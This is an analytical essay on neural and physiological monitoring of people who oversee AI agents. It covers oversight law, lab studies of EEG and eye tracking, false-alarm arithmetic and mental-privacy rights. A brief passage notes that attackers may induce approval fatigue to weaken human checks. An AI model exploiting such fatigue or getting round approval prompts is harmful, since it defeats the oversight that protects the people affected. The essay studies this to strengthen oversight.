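# Mental Privacy and the Neural Monitoring of People Who Oversee AI

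## Why an employer might monitor the nervous system of someone overseeing AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person, called an overseer, to check what an AI system produces or does and to correct or stop it when necessary. Overseers get tired, fall behind and come to trust systems that usually work, and researchers have begun to test whether sensors on the body can detect these problems. Neural monitoring means recording nervous-system activity to infer something about a person's state or judgement. An employer that used it on overseers might catch some lapses before they caused harm. The employer would also hold a running record of the overseers' attention, and possibly of their doubts and health. Such a record bears on mental privacy, which is a person's claim to control who has access to their mental states and to information that reveals them.

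### What an overseer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing a system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Intervening covers correcting an output, halting a process or passing a case to someone else. In one example, a hospital uses an AI tool to flag suspected bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist audits the resulting diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for gradual changes in how the tool performs.

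People often oversee AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, through approval prompts. The agent pauses before an action, such as deleting a file or making a payment, and a person allows or refuses it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* why testing before release cannot replace this oversight. Developers build agents to find their own way through a task, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and someone has to judge the actions as they happen.

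*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier philosophical work to list four things an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, the right intentions, and self-control, which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks. An employer can check fairly easily that the stop button works and that the overseer has been trained. It is harder to check whether the overseer is alert at a given moment, so an employer might want to use sensors.

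### Why law and safety practice rely on overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human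 Oversight* that these people can be employees who use the system in their ordinary work.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

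Neither article requires anyone to measure the overseer. The duty on automation bias falls on the provider, who must make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. An employer that wanted to justify headsets would have to rely on general phrases such as "necessary support". That justification seems weak, since an employer can also give support through staffing, breaks and a manageable queue.

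California's SB 947 deals with a narrower situation, discipline and dismissal. The chaptered text, reproduced by the legislative tracker GovBuddy in *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision, who can use the data behind the output or other relevant material, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it.

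SB 947 requires a human reviewer to oversee automated decisions, and the law could also protect overseers from their own employers. Its definition of an automated decision system covers software that uses machine learning or statistical modelling to issue a score that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. Software that produces an attention score from a headset would probably meet that definition once a manager used the score to discipline someone, including an employee whose job is to oversee another automated system.

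Much of the reliance on overseers comes from safety practice rather than statute. IMDA, the Singapore agency behind a governance framework for AI agents, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works. Vendors have built similar checkpoints. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's agent service, in which a person can confirm a proposed action or take back control and change its details. It also reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, in responses to a US government consultation, both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, in which people get used to the prompts and start to approve without looking. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to induce that fatigue on purpose, which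 would make a tired overseer a security problem as well as a quality problem.

### How overseers fail

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, is one of the three kinds of failure that matter most for the argument about sensors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automated checks did not catch. Participants often missed these defects while remaining highly confident.

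Loss of vigilance is a decline in sustained attention during long or repetitive monitoring. A possible example comes from software projects where people review code changes submitted by AI agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers over seven months and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review at the start of reviewers' experience to 0.79 at the end. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers probably weren't becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and reviewers may have been right to approve more if the agents improved. The study also measured changes over months, so it provides little evidence about how attention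 fades within a single shift.

Overload occurs when work demands more decisions or information than a person can handle in the time available. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing what agents showed them, because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

A sensor would be more useful against some of these problems than others. Drowsiness and strain have some bodily signs, but a person with automation bias may be rested and calm, and their attention score could look normal while they approve a harmful action. This weakens the case for attention monitoring as a response to Article 14, because automation bias is the one failure of the overseer's judgement that the article names.

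An employer could ask overseers how they feel or look at their approval records, but both methods have weaknesses. When Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one said that if they were very busy they might not even realise they were working mindlessly. Another noticed only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. Records of behaviour are also ambiguous. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, more likely because of a growing backlog than because of greater care. A sensor is attractive because it seems to offer evidence that depends neither on what overseers notice about themselves nor on guesses about why they were slow.

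### What the sensors record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. When large groups of neurons near the brain's surface are active together, they produce voltage changes, measured in millionths of a volt, that the sensors detect through the skull. Software separates the recording into rhythms of different speeds, some of which change as a person concentrates or becomes drowsy, but it does not produce a transcript of the person's thoughts. The software also has to remove voltages from blinking and jaw clenching, which are often larger than those from the brain. EEG can also capture responses to single events, such as the error-related potential, a brief, involuntary response that occurs after a person perceives an error, whether their own or a machine's.

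A passive brain-computer interface reads a person's brain activity while they work, without the person deliberately sending it commands. (In the better-known active kind, a paralysed person might move a cursor by imagining a movement.) The system usually needs calibration, in which the wearer performs easy and hard tasks, or works both rested and tired, while an algorithm learns which signal patterns go with which condition. The algorithm then compares new recordings with those patterns and produces a label or a score. An "attention score" therefore estimates how closely the last minute of signal resembles examples from calibration, and its meaning depends heavily on which examples were used.

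A simple wristband can sense heart rate by shining light into the skin and detecting the change in blood volume at each beat. Software then calculates heart rate and heart-rate variability, the small differences in the time between beats. The autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as breathing and digestion, helps to regulate both. Mental effort can affect these measures, but so can coffee, a flight of stairs, illness or pregnancy. The measures are therefore hard to interpret, and an employer looking for fatigue may instead detect signs of an illness or pregnancy.

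Eye tracking uses a camera, often with infrared light, to estimate where a person is looking. Many trackers also record pupil size and blinks. A tracker can show that a reviewer never looked at the amount of a payment, but not that a reviewer who did look understood that the amount was wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues combined gaze and pulse measurements with records of clicks and cursor movements partly because the same bodily response may reflect different mental processes depending on the task. Heart and eye measurements are physiological data, and statutes differ on whether they also count as neural data.

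### Four purposes for the same signals

The most limited use is a check of fitness for duty. The employer wants to know whether an overseer is currently able to do the job, much as a transport company might use a breath test. A short recording at the start of a shift could be enough to give a result of "fit" or "not fit". An overseer who was not fit would naturally rest or do different work.

To adapt the workload to an overseer's state, an employer has to measure that state during the shift. When the signals suggest strain or drowsiness, software might slow the queue, send a difficult case to a colleague or propose a break. No manager needs to see the readings, and the software could delete each one after acting on it.

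An employer could also treat the overseer's brain response as a judgement about the AI. Suppose the overseer presses "approve" and the headset then detects an error-related potential. The software could hold the action for a second look, or developers could use the response to train the agent. This is more intrusive than measuring alertness, because it attributes to the overseer an opinion about a particular action. It also leaves unclear whether the overseer's decision is the answer they gave by hand or the one the software inferred.

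Finally, a manager could use the scores to rank or discipline overseers, set their pay or decide whom to dismiss. A low score that would lead to a break under workload adaptation would then count against the overseer. SB 947 would require human corroboration if the employer relied primarily on the score to discipline or dismiss someone. Another California law, AB 1883, restricts workplace AI surveillance that collects nervous-system data, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

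The same recording can serve more than one of these purposes. An employer that stored minute-by-minute scores to pace the work could also use them in an annual review. The rule of purpose limitation is meant to prevent this. It bars an organisation from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it stated when it collected the data.

### Twenty reviewers and a locked button

A fictional company has twenty reviewers who approve or stop actions that AI agents propose, such as refunds, changes to customer accounts and deletions of files. Each reviewer wears an EEG headset that gives one attention score a minute, or 480 over an eight-hour shift. The employer wants to lock the approval button whenever a reviewer's score is low. The reviewer could still stop actions.

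The employer would probably present the lock as workload adaptation. Its purpose is reasonable, because nobody wants a half-asleep person to approve an irreversible deletion. But a lock is more noticeable than a slower queue. If the button locks eleven times in one afternoon, the reviewer's supervisor can learn of it from the approval log without seeing a score. If the software wrongly marked one minute in a hundred as inattentive, the team would also lose 96 minutes of approval time a day. The lock would not stop a reviewer who was wide awake but trusted the agents too much.

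Routine neural monitoring of AI overseers is still mostly a prospect. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closer to it than ordinary approval software does, since it measured people while they supervised an agent, but it was a controlled study and used gaze and pulse rather than EEG. Software companies currently respond to fatigue mainly by asking people for fewer decisions. As *Let the Agent Do It?* describes, Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in its coding agent partly to reduce approval fatigue, and some competing tools let a user grant permission for a whole session. Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human. Mitchell and colleagues instead suggest that employers rotate overseers and train them to recognise the signs of fatigue, neither of which requires neural monitoring.

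## What neural and physiological signals can show about an overseer

Two laboratory experiments come close to the situation of the twenty reviewers. In one, volunteers in EEG caps sorted objects seen from a simulated drone while an AI sometimes gave them the wrong answer. EEG helped when the AI was wrong, at least in a simulation run afterwards. In the other, programmers wearing sensor glasses checked a coding agent's work. Gaze and heart measures were little help in predicting which programmers would catch a mistake.

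### A drone task with misleading cues

For *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), Baker, Hinton and colleagues recruited 20 people and analysed data from 17, whose average age was 24. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and a 32-sensor EEG cap, and watched the ground from a drone that flew itself. When an object came into view, the AI marked it red if it classed the object as a target and blue if it did not. Participants knew the AI could be wrong. They had two and a half seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target", and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Half of the trials were in dim light, which made people slower and less accurate. The main results come from the dim-light trials, about 150 per person.

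For each participant, the researchers trained a support vector machine on the EEG from 0.2 seconds before the marker appeared to 0.8 seconds after it. This type of classifier looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. The researchers took a new example's distance from the boundary as a measure of the classifier's confidence.

The researchers formed the teams after the experiment by combining participants' individual answers into every possible team of two, four, six and eight people, which produced 24,310 different teams of eight. In a majority vote, each member's button press counted once. In an EEG-weighted vote, the classifier's prediction for each member replaced the button press, and confident predictions counted for more.

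| How an eight-person team decided (dim light) | Right when the AI cue was wrong | Right across all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| EEG-weighted vote | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| EEG and stated confidence combined | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Best individual in the team | 82.6% | 91.0% |

When the cue was wrong, a majority vote was less accurate than chance. Voting normally helps because different people make different mistakes, but here many team members had followed the same wrong cue. The EEG-weighted vote recovered much of the loss. It did not match the best individual in each team, although Baker and colleagues had predicted it would. An employer would not know in advance who that person was, but past performance might be a reasonable guide.

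Across all trials, the advantage of EEG almost disappears. Teams of eight did about as well weighting votes by stated confidence as by EEG, and in teams of two the EEG-weighted vote was less accurate than a simple majority vote (81.2% against 84.5%). When the cue was right, majority votes of eight people were correct 99.0% of the time, while the published figures imply that the EEG-weighted vote was correct only about 96% of the time. The figures also imply that the cue was wrong in about 17% of trials, or roughly 25 objects per person. EEG weighting could still be worthwhile where following a bad cue would do serious harm, but the combined method had the highest overall accuracy and seems more practical.

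The classifier relied mostly on signals from sensors towards the back and sides of the head, about 0.27 seconds after the marker appeared. Baker and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the visual system had registered the target even when participants went on to give the AI's answer. That is plausible for a shape that a person can recognise at a glance, but much less plausible for a refund that breaks a company rule, because the reviewer has to read and reason before recognising the violation.

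The simulation did not test how people would respond to a warning, which is the most important practical question, because participants never saw the classifier's output. In a live system they might look again, or start to ignore warnings after several false ones. Baker and colleagues argue that the simulation resembles remote operations, where team members often never meet. That reasonably justifies leaving out discussion between members, but not withholding the classifier's output. The researchers also cleaned the recordings afterwards, identifying traces of eye and muscle movement by hand, which a live system could not do.

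The 68.3% figure itself calls for caution. The researchers ran each tuned classifier on all of the person's valid trials, apparently including some it had been trained on, which would tend to inflate its accuracy. They describe the classifier as predicting whether a decision was correct, but do not make clear how that prediction became a vote for "target" or "non-target". If the software reversed a person's answer when it predicted a mistake, the EEG vote would still depend on the button press. The simulation produced more than 11.7 million team decisions, but all came from the same 17 people and about 300 objects, so the large number is weak evidence that the result would hold for anyone else.

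### Programmers and silent defects

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and introduced a silent defect, which passed the automated checks, in two more. In the other two, it introduced a visible failure, which the checks caught and a comment explained. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect was left unfixed, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

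In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have exposed the problem. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they did not see what it meant. There is no obvious way to use an attention score to tell a useful test from a useless one.

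Time was one of the most informative measurements the researchers could compare with these outcomes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks where they caught the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software can record time and typing without any sensor on the body.

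Across all participants, eye movements were fewer and smaller in tasks where the defect was repaired. But 16 people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and when the researchers compared each of these people with themselves, those differences were no longer reliable. The difference in the number of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per minute reversed. The first comparison may have reflected differences between people more than differences in how carefully they checked.

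Heart and breathing measures added nothing useful. The pulse sensor in the glasses was too noisy to analyse, and the sports watch's measures did not reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones, or correct code from faulty code. Some self-reports did somewhat better. Confidence ratings were almost useless, but participants rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where they caught the defect and 3.49 where they missed it. The thoroughness rating was useful mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating.

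Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that averages over a whole task could hide short lapses, and they did not record EEG, so a better sensor might still detect a signal. They also found a possible remedy that needs no sensor. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a recent failure makes people check more carefully for a short time.

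### From a brain response to a robot's reward

The error-related potential is more specific than a measure of attention because it follows a particular event. Researchers have used it to train robots by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and gradually favors those that earn more reward. The reward is often hard to design. A robot rewarded only for finishing the job may fail thousands of times without feedback on which actions were mistakes, and a person's brain response to each mistake could provide that feedback.

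The method in Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, works as follows:

1. EEG sensors record a person who is watching a robot, and software cuts out the short stretch of signal that follows each of the robot's actions.
2. The software filters the signal and keeps its slower waves, between 1 and 20 cycles per second, where error-related potentials appear.
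3. A decoder, which is a small neural network trained on labelled recordings from other people, estimates the probability *p* that the stretch contains an error-related potential.
4. The software turns this probability into a reward of 0.5 − *p*. If *p* is 0.8, the reward is −0.3. If *p* is 0.1, it is +0.4.
5. The software multiplies the result by a weight, α, and adds it to the ordinary reward for finishing the task and avoiding collisions. The robot then learns from the total.

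The results depend heavily on the weight, α. A simulated robot arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the brain signal and in 37% with α at 0.3. With α at 0.5, success fell to 14% and the arm had the fewest collisions on average, probably because its movements had become too cautious to complete the task.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that used a slightly different reward, 1 − *p*. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signal, never without it, and in 54% with a detailed, hand-designed reward. A weight of 0.7 worked best in this experiment, so the right weight seems to depend on the set-up. Kim's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports the same experiment with the same figures,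 so it is not an independent replication.

Both experiments reused EEG from an older public dataset, recorded while twelve people watched a real robot do something else, so nobody watched the simulated arm. Neither paper explains in detail how the researchers matched those recordings to the simulated arm's actions. The results suggest that a signal this noisy can still help to train a robot, but they are weaker evidence that a live observer could supply it.

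Decoder accuracy also varied between people. Kim, Shin and Lee report 70% to 90% for most of their twelve participants, but only slightly better than guessing for some. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reports average accuracies from 54% to 87.2% across 13 studies of people working with robots, mostly with mistakes that the researchers had staged. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten large EEG models and two smaller networks on many datasets. On a small error-related potential dataset from six people, the best result for people whose data was not used in training was about 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

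Training can tolerate this noise better than an approval system could. A robot learns over hundreds of thousands of steps, so many individual errors average out. After a reviewer approves a deletion, however, the software has to classify a single response correctly.

A more basic problem is that an error-related potential depends on the person perceiving the error. In more than half of the silent-defect tasks, the programmers never recognised the defect, so a headset would have had no such response to detect. The signal might help when a reviewer notices a slip just after pressing the button, but so would an "undo" option. Whether a brain response should ever outweigh the reviewer's stated answer is a separate question about mental privacy.

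### Why a sign of inattention does not prove inattention

Reverse inference means reasoning from a bodily signal back to the mental state that supposedly caused it. An experiment might show that inattentive people usually produce a certain signal. But an employer needs to know how often people who produce the signal are inattentive, which depends on what else produces it.

A rise in the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second, is an ambiguous sign of a lapse in attention. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* describes one experiment in which alpha power rose up to 20 seconds before people made errors, and another in which it rose about 10 seconds before people missed a target, probably because their attention had turned inward. But attention also turns inward when a reviewer looks away from the screen to work out whether a refund breaks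 the rules. *The Seductive Allure of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Neurotechnology* (Giattino, Kwong and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that brain activity has no direct, unique relationship with specific mental states. Pauses in typing are also ambiguous. Software that treated a long pause as a lapse would have more often flagged the programmers who caught defects than those who missed them.

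Responses to errors can also be ambiguous. *Evaluating robotic actions* asked people to judge a surgical training robot, using small lights to help them tell good actions from poor ones. The paper acknowledges that the lights themselves may have influenced the brain responses. In an office, a red warning banner could have the same effect, and the software might record a reaction to the banner as a judgement about the agent's action.

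The examples used to train an attention detector may also be wrong. Researchers often treat a missed target as a failure of attention, but Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a person can also miss more targets because they have changed how much evidence they require before responding. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such decisions, separates this criterion from sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from a non-target. Sensitivity is

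d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve.

Suppose a reviewer stops 80% of bad actions and 20% of good ones in the morning, then 60% of bad actions and 8% of good ones in the afternoon. Their detection rate has fallen, but d′ is about 1.7 in both cases. They can tell good from bad as well as before, but have become more reluctant to stop anything. That could be a serious safety problem, but the employer might solve it by changing the instructions or the penalty for interrupting work, while a rest break could easily leave the cause unaddressed.

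Researchers still dispute how much of the usual decline in performance over time is due to fatigue. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that changes in strategy and motivation account for much of it. *Strategy and Motivation, Rather Than Fatigue, Drive Age‐Related Differences in Sustained Attention* makes a similar case about differences between age groups. Some groups favour speed and others accuracy, people can switch partway through a task, and individuals differ widely in whether their performance declines at all. A detector trained on missed targets could therefore mistake a cautious or bored worker for a tired one.

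### Accuracy on a new person

Published accuracy figures depend heavily on whether the software was trained on recordings from the people it is tested on. *Practical flow state detection* (2026), a study of portable EEG headbands, reports 97% accuracy when the training and test data included recordings from the same people. For people who were not in the training data, accuracy was 82.75% at best and varied a lot from person to person.

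*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) explains the gap. EEG contains strong personal patterns, so software can do well by recognising the person instead of the condition. If most of one worker's recordings are labelled "tired", the software can usually get the label right by recognising that worker's EEG. This may affect the 91% accuracy for attention that *Machine Learning Enabled Reusable Adhesion, Entangled Network-Based Hydrogel* reports from 20 people, since the researchers appear to have split the pooled data without keeping each person's recordings together.

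Accuracy is usually lower when models are tested on new people. Lu and colleagues found that the best models were about 51% accurate at distinguishing three levels of vigilance and about 50% accurate for three levels of workload, where guessing would give 33%. Most of the models were still close to chance on workload even when the training data included other recordings from the people in the test. These were general-purpose models, and a system built for one job might do better. But the labels in the vigilance dataset were based on how much of the time people's eyes were closed, which a camera can measure more directly than EEG can.

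Wearable sensors have similar limits. In *Synheart Capacity* (2026), software that estimated stress and effort from body signals averaged 71% balanced accuracy on 21 people who were not in its training data, with a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points. Balanced accuracy gives each condition equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. In *Temporal Context and Architecture* (2026), which tested EEG decoding under more natural conditions, accuracy averaged 55.9% but ranged from 21% to 100% across individual tests on new people. Those tests did not measure attention at work, so they are evidence only of how much people can differ.

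### Fifty-six alarms in one shift

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if lapses are rare. Suppose that one of the twenty reviewers works a 480-minute shift, and that their attention lapses in 2% of those minutes. Suppose too that the headset has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of lapses, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 90% of attentive minutes. These are assumed figures, and generous ones given the results on new people. (Sensitivity here is a detection rate, unlike d′.)

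The reviewer has 9.6 minutes of lapses, and the headset flags 8.6 of them. It also flags 47 of the 470.4 attentive minutes, or 10%. About 9 of the roughly 56 alarms are therefore correct, so when an alarm sounds, the chance that the reviewer's attention has lapsed is roughly one in six.

| Assumptions | Alarms per shift | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses in 2% of minutes, 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 56 | 9 | 16% |
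| The same, but 99% specificity | 13 | 9 | 65% |
| The same, but 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity | 148 | 7 | 5% |
| The same, but lapses in 10% of minutes | 86 | 43 | 50% |

Overall accuracy can be misleading when lapses are rare. Software that always labelled the reviewer "attentive" would be right 98% of the time but never catch a lapse. For even half of the headset's alarms to be correct, its specificity would have to be about 98%.

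The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm locked the approval button for a minute, the twenty reviewers would lose almost 16 hours of approval time a day to false ones. A suggestion to take a break would do less harm, but reviewers who received 47 mistaken suggestions a shift would probably learn to dismiss them without looking, as people already do with approval prompts. A manager who treated each alarm as evidence against a reviewer would be wrong about five times out of six.

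An employer could wait for several low scores in a row before acting. That would remove many false alarms if they occurred at random, but they probably cluster, because a loose sensor or an unusual brain rhythm can disturb the signal for an hour. The employer would also miss short lapses, and an overseer can approve a harmful action within a minute.

### Calibration, movement, drift and health

Calibrating the software to each reviewer should reduce some of these errors, but only if the employer knows when that reviewer was paying attention. The difficulty of the calibration task is a poor guide, since a person can daydream through a hard task and concentrate on an easy one. Baker and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each participant, but recorded everything in a single session of about two and a half hours, so they did not test whether a classifier would still work the following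 week.

Movement is harder to control in an office than in a laboratory. A reviewer at work talks, drinks coffee and turns to look at a second screen. The resulting muscle noise can easily hide a brain signal, which Giattino and colleagues say shrinks about a thousandfold on its way to the scalp. Sensors also lose contact. When Lu and colleagues blanked out at least 60% of the EEG channels, most models fell to near chance on most tasks.

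Drift is a gradual change in the signal that is unrelated to the state the employer wants to measure. It can happen because skin dries, a headset slips, or caffeine wears off. The programmers in the sensor-glasses experiment became physiologically calmer over the session regardless of the kind of task, probably because they were getting used to the laboratory. Software calibrated in the morning might classify the same change as declining effort. The employer could recalibrate it during the day, but this would take up working time and require even more recordings.

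Disability and medication may cause errors that recalibration does not fix, and the experiments provide little evidence about such errors because of how participants were selected. Baker and colleagues' participants reported no history of neurological disorders. The 20 people in the headband study that reported 91% accuracy had taken no psychotropic drugs in the previous 24 hours. Dissanayake and colleagues needed people who could work without prescription glasses. These are reasonable choices for a laboratory, but a workforce includes people with epilepsy, people who take medication for depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and many people who wear glasses.

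The errors may affect some reviewers more than others. In tests by Lu and colleagues, software could sometimes sort people by diagnosis from EEG alone. The best model reached about 67% for ADHD. For depression, one model reached 99% on one dataset, but the same kind of test on another dataset gave results close to chance. These results are inconsistent, but a detector trained on people without a condition could still mistake a feature of the condition, or an effect of its treatment, for inattention. If specificity were 70% for one reviewer and 90% for the rest, that reviewer would receive about 141 false alarms in a shift instead of 47, despite being equally attentive.

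## Mental privacy as a right and the objections to it

An employer that acts on false alarms treats attentive reviewers unfairly, and a more accurate headset would reduce that unfairness. But it would strengthen a separate objection, that some of what happens in a reviewer's mind is none of the employer's business. Legal scholars have tried to express this objection through several rights, some already in treaties and others only proposed.

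### Four rights that concern the mind

Much of the debate goes back to *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017), which proposed human rights to mental privacy, cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Psychological continuity, which concerns a person's sense of identity over time, has little to do with monitoring. Freedom of thought is more relevant, and human-rights treaties already protect it.

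Ienca and Andorno define mental privacy as covering brain information that a device has recorded, including information the person does not consciously control. In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) use a broader working definition: a right not to reveal any unexpressed mental state. Suppose a reviewer wears a headset that adjusts the pace of her work queue, and a supervisor opens the stored recordings without permission and learns that she was drowsy one afternoon. The supervisor has violated her mental privacy, even though she chose to wear the headset, nobody interfered with her brain, and drowsiness is not a thought in the usual sense.

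Cognitive liberty is a proposed right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experience. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz includes both the freedom to change one's mental states with neurotechnology and the freedom to refuse it, while Ienca and Andorno concentrate on refusal. An employer that made every reviewer wear a headset would violate cognitive liberty even if the headset showed its score only to the wearer and erased it a second later. The reviewers would keep their mental privacy because nobody else would learn anything, but they would lose the freedom to refuse the headset.

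Ienca and Andorno set three conditions for a threat to mental integrity. Someone must gain direct access to a person's neural signals and manipulate them, do so without informed consent, and cause physical or psychological harm. An EEG headset only records, so it cannot meet these conditions by itself, but a headband that stimulates the brain could. Suppose a reviewer buys one to help her concentrate, and a technician secretly raises the current, which gives her headaches for weeks. This would meet all three conditions, even though nobody has read her mind or pressured her into wearing the band.

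According to Ligthart and colleagues, freedom of thought means at least that nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts or alter their thoughts impermissibly. Suppose a reviewer tells her colleagues that AI agents should never handle refunds, and the company dismisses her for that opinion even though she still applies its rules correctly. The company has punished her for a thought, although she disclosed it freely and no device was involved.

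These examples are separate only under fairly narrow definitions. Bublitz's version of cognitive liberty also covers the use of neurotechnology without consent, which would include the technician's tampering. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar and the author of *The Battle for Your Brain*, treats cognitive liberty as an umbrella for self-determination, freedom of thought and mental privacy, according to *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*. By her definition, the supervisor who opened the recordings also violated cognitive liberty. The narrow definitions seem more useful for judging a particular headset, because each identifies a different thing the employer would have to change.

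### An argument for special protection

Ienca and Andorno supply most of the material for the following argument:

1. People cannot reliably withhold their neural signals.
2. Those signals can reveal mental states that a person has not expressed.
3. People need control over who learns of such states if they are to think and decide for themselves.
4. An employer therefore needs a stronger justification for collecting neural signals than for ordinary observation at work.

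People normally choose what to disclose. A reviewer who thinks the refund policy is foolish can keep quiet in a meeting and complain at home. For this reason Ienca and Andorno describe privacy as an ability as well as a right, and they argue that people have no comparable filter for brain signals. A reviewer can still take off the headset or spoil the recording by clenching her jaw, and Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, discusses researchers' argument that decoding depends partly on the wearer's cooperation or resistance. But these tactics block everything at once, so she cannot reveal that she is awake while hiding that she doubts the agent. People therefore cannot withhold neural signals selectively, though they have little more control over their pupils or heart rate.

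The claim that neural signals reveal unexpressed states is currently the weakest part of the argument. Ienca and Andorno cite an experiment in which researchers could tell from brain activity, with 70% accuracy, whether a person secretly intended to add or subtract two numbers. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers already knew there were only two possibilities. The tests by Lu and colleagues showed that decoders can do little better than chance at recognising a new person's response to an error. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, add that a headset could measure attention reliably and still not show whether a worker was concentrating on the job or on a phone. Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, suspected that neurotechnology would not cause widespread human-rights concerns for another decade.

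Weak decoding still leaves grounds to object to monitoring, but they are somewhat different. The employer learns something the reviewer had kept to herself when a detector is right, but forms a false belief about her mind, and may act on it, when the detector is wrong. Horiuchi points out that a score can affect a decision about someone's job whether or not it is true. The harm from false scores is mainly unfairness, and better accuracy would reduce it while making the loss of privacy worse.

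Keeping recordings that nobody can interpret well today is also a privacy problem, because a future decoder may extract more from them. Removing the reviewer's name might not help much. Ienca and Andorno describe an experiment in which a computer identified 45 volunteers with 94% accuracy from their brains' responses to a list of 75 acronyms. These points count heavily against storing raw EEG, but much less against a device that calculates a drowsiness warning and immediately deletes the signal.

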